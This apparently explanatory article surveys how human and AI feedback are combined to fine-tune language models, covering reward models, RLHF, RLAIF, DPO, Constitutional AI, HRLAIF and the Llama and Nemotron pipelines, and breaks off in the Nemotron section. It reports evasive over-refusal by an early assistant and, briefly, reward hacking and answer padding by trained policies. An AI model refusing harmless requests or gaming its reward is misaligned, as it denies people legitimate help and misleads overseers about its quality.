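# Combining human and AI feedback to fine-tune language models

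## Human feedback, AI feedback and the ways to combine them

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further to change how it behaves. A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. Patel (2025) notes in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that such a model may answer a question with more questions, because its training text contained lists of them. To make the model useful, developers need many judgements about which answers are good. People can provide these judgements, but they are slow and expensive. Another language model can provide them in bulk at low cost, but it makes errors of its own. Many developers use both. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that systems trained on model judgements often keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

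### From a preference pair to a fine-tuned model

The basic unit of this feedback is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records that preference but not the reason for it, which could have been the correct name, the polite caution or the length.

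A reward model turns many such labels into a score. It is usually a language model whose text output the developers have replaced with a single number, r. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer −0.3. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people would pick the Ramaphosa answer 82% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(winner's score − loser's score) over all the pairs. The user picked the Ramaphosa answer, so the loss for this pair is 0.20. Had the user picked the Zuma answer, the loss would have been 1.70 and its gradient with respect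 to the scores four and a half times as large. A wrong label that contradicts the current scores therefore does more damage than its share of the data suggests. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

The pair affects the policy, the language model the developers want to improve, only through the reward model. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When later asked about the president of Brazil, the policy may give a correct name or merely a longer and more cautious reply, depending on which feature of the preferred answers the reward model has learned to score highly.

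### SFT, RLHF, RLAIF and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers rather than comparisons. The model still learns to predict the next word, as it did in its first training, but from a much smaller and better collection of text. Somebody has to write those examples, and most people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers can also have the model write several answers to a prompt and train it on the best one, which is called rejection sampling. People can pick the best answer, or, as Patel explains, a model trained on an initial batch of human labels can take over.

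Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the whole route from pair to reward model to policy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with a model called InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own. About 13,000 prompts went into SFT, 33,000 into the reward model and 31,000 into the final stage, which needed no human labels because the reward model stood in for the contractors. The algorithm of that final stage, proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy in small steps towards this goal:

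maximise: average reward − τ × KL(policy, SFT model)

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange answers that happen to score well. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

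Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the labels come from an AI judge, a language model prompted or trained to compare, score or label answers. The steps after labelling can stay the same, so any consistent difference between the judge's preferences and people's can pass through the reward model into the policy.

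Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences with a simple cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the penalised goal above, which has an exact solution. In that solution the reward of an answer equals τ times the logarithm of a ratio, the policy's probability of the answer over the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. If A is the preferred answer, the loss for one pair is:

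−log σ( β × [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and β is the same constant as τ. Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The term in brackets is then 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the implied preference for A is only about 53%, so training on this pair continues to raise the probability of A relative to B. The formula is the same whether the labels come from people or an AI judge.

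### Noise and bias

Noise is random error, such as a tired annotator clicking on the wrong answer. Bias is error in a consistent direction. Spending more money on labels from the same source helps average out the noise but doesn't remove the bias.

Suppose that length is irrelevant to quality in 1,000 preference pairs, so the longer answer is better in 500 and the shorter in 500. Human annotators mislabel 20% of the pairs at random, 100 on each side, so they choose the longer answer 400 + 100 = 500 times. An AI judge also mislabels 200 pairs, but always by choosing the longer answer when the shorter is better, so it chooses the longer answer 500 + 200 = 700 times. Both sets of labels are 80% correct. A reward model trained on the annotators' labels learns no bonus for length, but one trained on the judge's labels can learn one, and the policy then learns to pad its answers. The bonus would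 be about 0.85 on the Bradley–Terry scale if length were the only thing the reward model measured (σ(0.85) ≈ 0.70).

With 1,000 labels, the sampling error on the longer answer's share of wins is about 1.6 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is a tenth of that. As labels are added, the annotators' figure approaches the correct value of 50%, while the judge's approaches 70% and remains wrong despite looking very precise. Asking the judge again about the same pair doesn't correct its error either. A majority vote of three independent annotators, each right 80% of the time, is right about 90% of the time, but a perfectly consistent judge that gets the pair wrong makes the same mistake all three times. Noise still shrinks the gaps between scores, and averaging it out requires paying for more labels.

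Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate the two errors by sending a judge the same prompt twice and measuring how often its verdict changes. They then alter something that should not matter and measure again. Their measure of bias, the "excess", is the increase in the share of verdicts that change. A judge that changes 9% of its verdicts on repetition and 15% after the alteration has an excess of 6 percentage points.

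A judge's consistency is poor evidence that it is right. Eight of the judges tested were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Six of these repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on a set of varied user questions, so they had almost no noise. Yet on questions with definite answers, giving the better response an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop could reflect sound judgement, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may also have made them less clear.

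Real judges do not all lean the same way on length.

- Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that reward models and AI judges chose a padded answer over its plainer twin 60.1% of the time.
- Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, scored five judges by how often they chose the longer answer minus how often they chose the shorter, and got values from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. The test had only 50 pairs, so the small negative value may be chance.
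- Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their general-purpose judges from 2026 marked padding down, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it.

A correction built for one judge could thus make matters worse with its successor.

Researchers measure AI judges against human labels, but people have biases too. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a comparison of speech models, measured a bias towards longer responses of 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for human ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 human-labelled examples from a popular reward-model training set. Where only one of the two answers used a list format, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. Some of those lists were surely easier to read, but the labels alone don't show how many.

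### Where people can enter a mostly automatic pipeline

If a model does most of the labelling, the developers have to decide how to use the remaining human hours. There are six main options.

- People judge one quality of the answers and a model judges another, as in Constitutional AI, the first well-known mixed pipeline.
- People label a small set of examples, or write the criteria, from which an AI judge then works through the rest.
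- People label fresh answers in each round of training, while models produce or filter the remaining data.
- An AI judge keeps the cases it is sure about and people take the doubtful ones.
- A model writes the training examples and people review, edit or discard them.
- People label a sample that the AI judge has labelled too, and the gap between the two sets of labels serves to correct the rest.

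Most of the irrelevant cues that Lukassen and colleagues tried on the typed decision models changed close calls. Of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, 30% flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. If people checked only the doubtful cases, they would catch many of these flips. But an emotional tone, or an invented citation attached to the better answer, also flipped confident verdicts, which people would not see.

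### What counts as evidence

Researchers judge these pipelines by three measures. Label accuracy is the share of labels that agree with a trusted reference, normally careful human work. A reward-model benchmark tests how often a trained reward model ranks the right answer first on prompts it has not seen. Developers ultimately care about the fine-tuned policy's behaviour, which they measure by having people compare its answers with a baseline's or by giving it tasks with known solutions. A gain in one measure need not carry over to the next. For example, the two sets of labels above are both 80% correct but would produce different reward models.

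A reward model's benchmark score also does not reliably predict the quality of a policy trained with it. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right answer among four. They first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 ready-made answers, and benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87). Then they trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. The benchmark identified the poor reward models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies, notably those built on a different line of models from the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is a prerequisite for strong RLHF but "not sufficient".

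Part of the reason, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, is that during training the reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, which can differ a good deal from the benchmark's. These answers also change during training as the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates and that were rare or absent in the original pairs. Moving towards overrated answers is usually called reward hacking.

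In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on outside tests, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

Lai and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can pick the right answer for the wrong reason, such as preferring a comforting reply for its bullet points and not its empathy. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. This fits the collapse, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence that the two policies diverged. It compares only two judges, and Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons (partly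 from human reviews) and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

It matters who measured an improvement in behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that many evaluations now rely partly or wholly on AI judges. If the same judge labels the training data and scores the finished policy, any bias it has toward long answers will be counted as progress. Attributing a gain to the human feedback in a mixed pipeline requires running the same pipeline without it, ideally with the money saved spent on more AI labels. A comparison with the model before fine-tuning shows only that the human and AI labels helped in combination.

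## Constitutional AI: people judge helpfulness, a model judges harmlessness

By 2022 Anthropic had trained an assistant by RLHF on two sets of human comparisons. For one set, crowdworkers hired through online work platforms picked the more helpful of two answers in ordinary conversations. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies in separate conversations and compared the answers for harm. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. An assistant that answers everything with "I can't answer that" is harmless but useless. Anthropic (2023) traced the evasiveness to the labels, because crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive replies to unethical requests.

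In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a model's. The model bases its labels on a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain English. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one reason for the change was the high cost of hiring people to label harmful content.

The method starts from a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained by RLHF on the helpfulness labels alone. This model follows almost any instruction, including a request for help with a crime. It also follows instructions to criticize its own answers, and the first stage relies on this.

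### Stage one: critique and revision

In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The helpful-only model advises going at a busy time and picking small items such as candy. The researchers then instruct it to criticise its answer, and after that to rewrite it. These two instructions make up one principle. A general principle asks the model to find anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" in its answer, while others focus on a particular kind of harm.

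The model's critique is that the answer gave practical advice on committing a crime, and that stealing cheap goods can hurt poorer communities and store employees. The revised answer advises against theft and suggests food banks and assistance programmes for a user who can't afford groceries.

The researchers ran this step four times per prompt, each time on the latest answer and with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. On the grocery question, the later rounds added little. In the second critique, the model wrote that the answer was perfect. In the third, it wrote that the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which the answer already did. The fourth critique was about the effect on young children, although nobody had mentioned any, and the last revision dropped the point about the law.

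Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well, as measured by a reward model trained on human labels. The researchers kept the critiques because written reasons might make the process more transparent, though that benefit is doubtful when the critique is wrong and the revision is good anyway. On similar reward models, each further revision scored higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness.

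The revisions then serve as SFT data. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 hostile prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the other 140,335. With four revisions per prompt, this gave about 731,000 answers. To keep the model useful, they also included two answers from the helpful-only model for each of 135,296 ordinary prompts written by crowdworkers. They fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on this mixture so that the policy would already handle hostile prompts reasonably well when reinforcement learning began.

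### Stage two: labels from probabilities

The fine-tuned model now writes two answers to each hostile prompt. Suppose that for the grocery question, answer A advises against theft and mentions food banks, while answer B lists items without security tags. An AI judge receives the conversation, both answers and a principle drawn from a second list of 16. Under one of these principles, the judge should choose the less harmful answer, the one "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

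The judge is usually a pretrained language model. The researchers read the probabilities it assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text, so it doesn't have to write an answer. If these probabilities are 0.54 and 0.06, with the rest spread over other continuations, dividing each by their sum gives 0.9 and 0.1. The pair is then labeled 0.9 in favor of A instead of simply "A wins".

A reward model can learn from such a soft label with a small change to the Bradley–Terry loss. If q is the label and d is the score of A minus the score of B, the loss is:

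−q × log σ(d) − (1 − q) × log σ(−d)

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = q, or d = log(q / (1 − q)). For q = 0.9, that gap is about 2.2. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training on that pair keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts it gave a 90% probability were right about 90% of the time.

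The researchers also tried having the helpful-only model act as the judge and reason step by step before choosing. The reasoning usually ends by naming the better answer, so the probability that follows is near 0 or 1 even when the case was close. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers clamped every probability to between 40% and 60%. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a target gap of 4.6 between the two scores, while a label clamped to 0.6 corresponds to a gap of only 0.4. Clamping preserves which answer the judge chose but removes most of the information about how sure it was.

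Bai and colleagues then trained a single reward model on the human helpfulness labels and the AI harmlessness labels. People had supplied about 43% of the comparisons. They compared answers to ordinary requests, while a language model compared answers to hostile ones. The reward model therefore has to infer from the conversation whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters. For example, it should give a high score to directions to the grocery store and a low score to instructions for robbing it.

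The last step is ordinary RLHF with this reward model, starting from the stage-one model. It used about 1.28 million prompts, 14% of them written by people. The stage-one model also wrote the answers that the judge compared, so early in training the policy's outputs resemble those the reward model was trained on.

### Where people remain

Bai and colleagues removed human labels from one part of the pipeline and kept people in several others.

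| Part of the pipeline | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for revising, 16 for comparing | none |
| Hostile prompts, stage one | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | none |
| Harmlessness comparisons | none | 182,831 |
| Head-to-head tests of the finished models | 18,409 comparisons | none |

The human helpfulness labels affect more of the training than the table shows. They were first used to train the helpful-only model, which wrote the initial answers, critiques and revisions, and later to help train the final reward model. Bai and colleagues expected that prompting alone could eventually replace these labels too, but they did not test this.

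The principles replaced a large amount of human labelling with very little text. Bai and colleagues say they chose them in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group of stakeholders should rewrite them before any serious use. A badly worded principle affects every pair the judge applies it to, whereas an annotator with odd views affects only the pairs they label. Patel similarly points out that consistency spreads a flawed principle as efficiently as a good one. Drawing from 16 principles limits the damage from any one of them, and Bai and colleagues found that it gave a more robust reward model than using the same principle throughout.

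The division of labour also leaves each quality with only one kind of judge. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. Constitutional AI has only one measure against each fault. If the AI judge consistently overlooks some kind of harm, the helpfulness labels are unlikely to correct it, because the people who gave them were comparing responses for helpfulness. People first check the judge's work in the final evaluation.

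### What crowdworkers thought of the result

Before training on AI labels, Bai and colleagues checked whether a model could recognise the better of two answers. They wrote 438 pairs of answers that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, including some in which the worse answer was evasive. Larger models did better, and reasoning step by step helped them further. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, did almost as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

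To evaluate the finished models, crowdworkers held conversations in which two models answered each message and the worker picked the better answer. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. Bai and colleagues converted these into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, which is based on the same idea as Bradley–Terry.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" compares the constitutional model with two RLHF baselines, one trained on human labels for helpfulness only and the other on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional model was significantly more harmless than either, without a great loss of helpfulness. After stage one alone, the model was less helpful than both baselines and more harmful than the one trained on both kinds of label, so it became more harmless than that baseline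 only after training on AI labels in stage two. Having the judge model reason before labelling made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

This result favours AI labels less clearly than it appears to, because the crowdworkers who labelled the baseline's training data and those who tested the finished models followed different instructions. The first group was not told to mark down evasive replies. The second was told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The all-human baseline was therefore marked down for evasiveness that its training data had rewarded, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the new instruction probably lowered its score. The testers also came from a different company, Surge AI, and the constitutional model began reinforcement learning from the stage-one policy, while the baselines began from a plain pretrained model.

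A fairer test would have included a baseline trained on human harmlessness labels collected under the new instruction. The experiment shows that AI labels with good instructions beat human labels with poor ones, but not which source is better when both have good instructions.

Bai and colleagues also trained a model to predict how harmful, from 0 to 4, a crowdworker would rate a whole conversation, and used it to score answers to 64 hostile prompts. The helpful-only model became more harmful as training went on, while the all-human baseline and the constitutional model both became less harmful, so training on human labels had reduced harmfulness too. Part of the constitutional model's lead in the head-to-head tests probably came from the fact that it explained its refusals.

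AI labels for harmlessness have some support from outside Anthropic. Patel reports that in a later study by Lee and colleagues at Google, human evaluators rated models trained on AI feedback as more harmless than models trained on human feedback. The study also used AI labels for summaries and for helpfulness, the quality that Anthropic had people judge.

Even if AI labels are no more accurate than human ones, they are easier to revise. With too much training, the constitutional model became preachy. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly said no, but then assured the user that they were valued and worthy. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. To make this change, they could edit a sentence and run the AI labelling again, whereas human annotators would have needed new instructions and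 another round of paid labelling.

### HRLAIF: when the model judges helpfulness too

Constitutional AI left helpfulness to people, and a helpful answer usually has to be correct. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent tested what happens when an AI judges helpfulness too. They trained a Chinese and English model of 13 billion parameters on labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each of 18,500 prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo compared every pair of nine answers in both orders.

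About 20 annotators then graded answers to 240 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They recorded which of two answers they preferred and separately marked each answer as satisfactory or not. A satisfactory answer had to be honest, harmless and of real help.

| Model | Preference win ratio against the starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before reinforcement learning | 50% | 62.92% |
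| Plain AI feedback, middle of training | 58.13% | 58.33% |
| Plain AI feedback, late in training | 54.37% | 54.58% |
| HRLAIF, middle of training | 56.87% | 65.00% |

After training with plain AI feedback, the model gave answers that annotators preferred more often but found satisfactory less often. Two of Li and colleagues' examples show how both can happen. Asked for the final cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, the starting model and the trained model both gave $28.75, but the trained model also showed the calculation and won the comparison. Asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model gave the line and stopped, while the trained model quoted a long passage and added a commentary that was partly wrong. The extra detail helped the model win comparisons when the answer was right, but it also gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

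The problem came from the labels. Li and colleagues had people check 500 pairs from each main category of prompt. The judge agreed with them on 78% of pairs for open questions, but only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, where it did no better than chance. It tended to reward detailed and attractive answers whether or not they were correct, so its errors were systematic rather than random.

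For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, HRLAIF's judge first checks each final answer against a known correct one. A correct answer beats a wrong one, and two wrong answers count as a tie, which adds nothing to the reward model's loss. The judge compares the reasoning only when both answers are correct. This raised label accuracy to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice, and increased the cost per prompt from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

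In HRLAIF (Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback), Li and colleagues use "hybrid" to mean AI labelling in several phases that vary with the category of prompt. Patel instead describes the method as a hybrid of AI and human feedback. The AI judge's output decides the preference labels, though people may help prepare the known answers, which come with most public datasets and which annotators can write for private ones. People also checked samples of the labels and graded the finished models. But Li and colleagues trained no model on human preference labels for comparison, so their results can't show what such labels would have added.

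The differences in satisfaction are also small. Of the 240 prompts, the starting model answered 151 satisfactorily, the model with plain AI feedback 140, and HRLAIF 156. HRLAIF's gain of five answers over the starting model could easily be chance. The decline under plain AI feedback is more convincing, because it grew steadily across three measurements during training and other tests also showed a decline. After 360 training steps, the average score on four standard benchmarks had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with plain AI feedback, but stayed at 47.3 with HRLAIF. With still longer training, results worsened under both methods.

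More accurate labels did not always produce better answers either. The accuracy of the mathematics labels rose by 24 percentage points, but annotators found 25% of mathematics answers satisfactory before training, after plain AI feedback and after HRLAIF. On multiple-choice questions, the share rose from 60% to 75%, but the category had only 20 prompts, so the gain was three answers.

AI feedback worked better for harmlessness. Plain AI feedback reduced the share of toxic answers on an automatic test from 1.84% to 0.76%, at the same point in training where the benchmark scores had collapsed. HRLAIF reduced it to 0.61%, partly by using 1,000 pairs in which the model had rewritten its own harmful answers, much as in the first stage of Anthropic's method. These results support Bai and colleagues' decision to have people judge helpfulness and a model judge harmlessness, at least with the AI judges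 of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo could help make a model less toxic even though it couldn't tell which of two multiple-choice answers was right. A current model would surely do much better on those questions, but Li and colleagues expected a stronger judge to reduce the problem without removing it, since no judge checks every detail of a long answer.

### What Anthropic says about current Claude models

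In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models. It replaced a list of separate principles with a long explanation of which values Claude should have and why. Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including conversations, answers that fit the constitution and rankings of possible answers. The rankings are a form of AI feedback, as in stage two of the 2022 method, but Anthropic says its approach has "evolved significantly" since it began using Constitutional AI on Claude in 2023. In a 2026 research post, Anthropic describes three parts of this training: synthetic documents that reflect the constitution, SFT on good answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning on a varied set of tasks.

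People still take part. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, crowdworkers help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. It also states that Anthropic may train on chats users reported with the feedback buttons, and that some of the synthetic data came from unreleased Anthropic models.

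None of these statements gives the number or ratio of human and AI comparisons, or specifies whether people still judge helpfulness while a model judges harmlessness. The mention of safety evaluation shows that people assess harm, but they could be testing finished models rather than labelling training data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two other models from 2026.

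Anthropic does publish results on the problem that led to Constitutional AI. It reports that Opus 5 refuses harmless requests about as rarely as any recent model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, that model also rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave harmless answers to harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal substances. Outsiders can't tell how much human or AI feedback contributed to these results without knowing the proportions of each.

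## Llama and Nemotron: alternating human annotation with model-generated data

Anthropic had people judge helpfulness and a model judge harmlessness. Meta and NVIDIA instead alternated between human annotation and model-generated data. People annotate a batch of answers, the developers train a better model on the results, that model writes new training data, and people annotate again. Meta used this cycle for Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024), two families of freely downloadable language models. NVIDIA used it for Nemotron-4 340B (2024) but left people out of most of it. Newer models have long overtaken all three, but the technical reports for these three describe the cycle in unusual detail.

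### Why old comparisons go stale

A reward model learns only from the kinds of answers that people have compared. Suppose that in a first batch, answers to the question about the South African president give either an outdated name, or the right name with a caution to check a recent source. People pick the second kind, so the reward model learns to score both the right name and the caution highly. After training, the policy nearly always gives both. The useful comparison is now between an answer with one caution and an answer with four, but the reward model was not trained on any such pair. It may keep rewarding caution, which would lead the policy to add more. New comparisons between the policy's current answers would show that people find four cautions tiresome.

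*Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it has seen, so Meta collected new comparisons with the latest model before each new round of tuning. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, places the problem among high-reward answers. The first model's answers mostly earn low rewards, so the reward model has had little training in ranking good ones.

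Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the remedy on AlpacaFarm, a controlled benchmark. Over successive rounds, the reward models matched the true preferences more closely, and the policy tended to exploit their quirks less. Even with new labels, though, the policy often failed to recover from early exploitation, depending on how the researchers initialised it in each round.

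### Llama 2: fourteen weekly batches

Meta first paid people to write example answers for SFT. It set aside millions of examples from outside datasets, got better results with a smaller number of its own, and stopped collecting them at 27,540. The researchers then compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's and were surprised that the model's were often just as good. They concluded that annotators could spend more of their time comparing answers.

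For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model and picked the better one. The annotator also marked how much better it was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Helpfulness and safety had separate instructions and separate reward models. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. The last four batches made up more than half the total.

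Meta used these labels to train five successive versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The early versions used only rejection sampling, in which the reward model selected the best of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. Meta then trained both that model and the smaller ones on the selected answers. It added PPO after V4.

When Meta trained V3 only on answers from V2, the model from the previous round, V3 became worse at writing rhyming lines in poems. For later versions, the researchers added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this solved the problem, but give no figures.

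The comparisons also became harder to learn from. As the policy improved, annotators more often saw two equally good answers, and the share of these near-ties rose steeply from batch to batch. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but on only 54.7% of the near-ties, where chance agreement would be 50%. Meta collected most of its labels when the answers were hardest to tell apart, but the reward models were still gaining accuracy from additional data at the end.

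### One round of Llama 3

Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of fine-tuning. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each round had five main steps:

1. People compare answers written by models. Annotators hold conversations with the models and at each turn choose between answers from two of them. They grade the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They can then improve it, either by editing the text or by telling the model what to change.
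2. These human labels train a reward model. It learns from the comparisons of every round so far, except those in which the two answers were similar in quality.
3. Models write and select new answers. For each prompt from the annotation work, one of the best current models writes between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model picks one.
4. SFT uses mostly model-written data. It combines the selected answers with synthetic examples for particular skills and a small amount of material that people curated.
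5. DPO uses human labels again, but mainly from the latest batches, because those answers are closest to what the current policy writes.

The improved models then supply answers for the next round of comparisons, on harder prompts.

For Llama 2, Meta tried using the grades of how much better the winning answer was to set a margin m in the reward model's loss, −log σ(winner's score − loser's score − m). The margin was 0 for a near-tie and as high as 3 for a "significantly better" answer, which pushes the scores of clearly different answers further apart. These margins raised average accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.9%. For Llama 3, Meta dropped the margin and used the grades as a filter, keeping only pairs in the top two grades.

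When the chosen answer is edited, the reward model is trained on a ranking of the edited, chosen and rejected answers, from best to worst, which contains three preference pairs. The edited answer can also be better than anything the models wrote unaided, which is useful if the reward model's training data contains few good answers. The model wrote some of the edits itself, because annotators could give it feedback and let it revise its answer. Meta had edits for only some prompts and did not report how much they improved the reward model.

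Meta reported what share of Llama 3's human comparisons fell into each category, but not the total number. General English made up 82%, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%.

Rejection sampling lets the developers get more out of each label. Suppose the policy writes a very good answer one time in five. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, in 10 attempts, and nearly 100% in 30. But more attempts also make it more likely that the reward model will pick a bad answer. If 2% of answers have a flaw that the reward model wrongly scores as excellent, at least one such answer will appear in 18% of sets of 10 and 45% of sets of 30, and the reward model will tend to pick it. A stale reward model therefore does damage during rejection sampling too, before DPO begins.

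Selection matters because a model can't improve much by copying itself. Meta found that the smaller Llama 3 models got much better at coding when trained on data from a larger one. Training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own coding data did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then had the model write tests for its programs, ran them, and gave it any error messages so it could try again. Only conversations in which the program passed every check were kept. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. This method produced about a million of the more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples.

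Meta had earlier Llama 3 models grade coding answers and kept only those with full marks, but benchmark results fell because this filter removed too many hard problems. The researchers had to revise some of the hardest answers until they passed. For general data, the reward model's quality scores often disagreed with those of a prompted Llama model, so Meta kept examples that either model rated highly.

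Human annotations made up an even smaller share of the SFT data in other languages, at 2.4%. Rejection-sampled answers made up 18.8%, translated reasoning problems made up 34.6%, and the rest came from existing language datasets.

### Nemotron-4 340B: a human seed for synthetic data

NVIDIA used much less human annotation. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports about 20,000 human-annotated items, 10,000 for SFT and 10,000 in a preference dataset called HelpSteer2, and states that models generated over 98% of the fine-tuning data. The human-annotated items make up 1.4% of the roughly 1.46 million examples used across all stages. However, 800,000 of those examples were synthetic coding exercises. If all 10,000 human SFT items went into the general SFT mixture of 200,000, people supplied 5% of that stage. NVIDIA also used prompts from real chatbot users and some public datasets with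 human annotations, so people contributed more than the 98% figure suggests.

A reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 items rates each answer on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum combines these ratings into one score. NVIDIA found that separate ratings made it easier to distinguish answers that were helpful from those that were only long.

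This reward model then labelled most of the synthetic preference pairs. For early versions of the data, NVIDIA had prompted a language model to compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and kept the pair only if the two results agreed. NVIDIA switched because the reward model was right on 87% of a benchmark's hardest chat comparisons, while the prompted model was right on only 54%. Where a maths problem had a known answer, or a program could check whether an answer followed an instruction, NVIDIA used that instead of either model.

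The models that wrote the data changed as well:

- Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an existing open model from the company Mistral, wrote the first set of conversations and answers. NVIDIA used them to fine-tune an early version of its own 340-billion-parameter model, whose pretraining was still under way.
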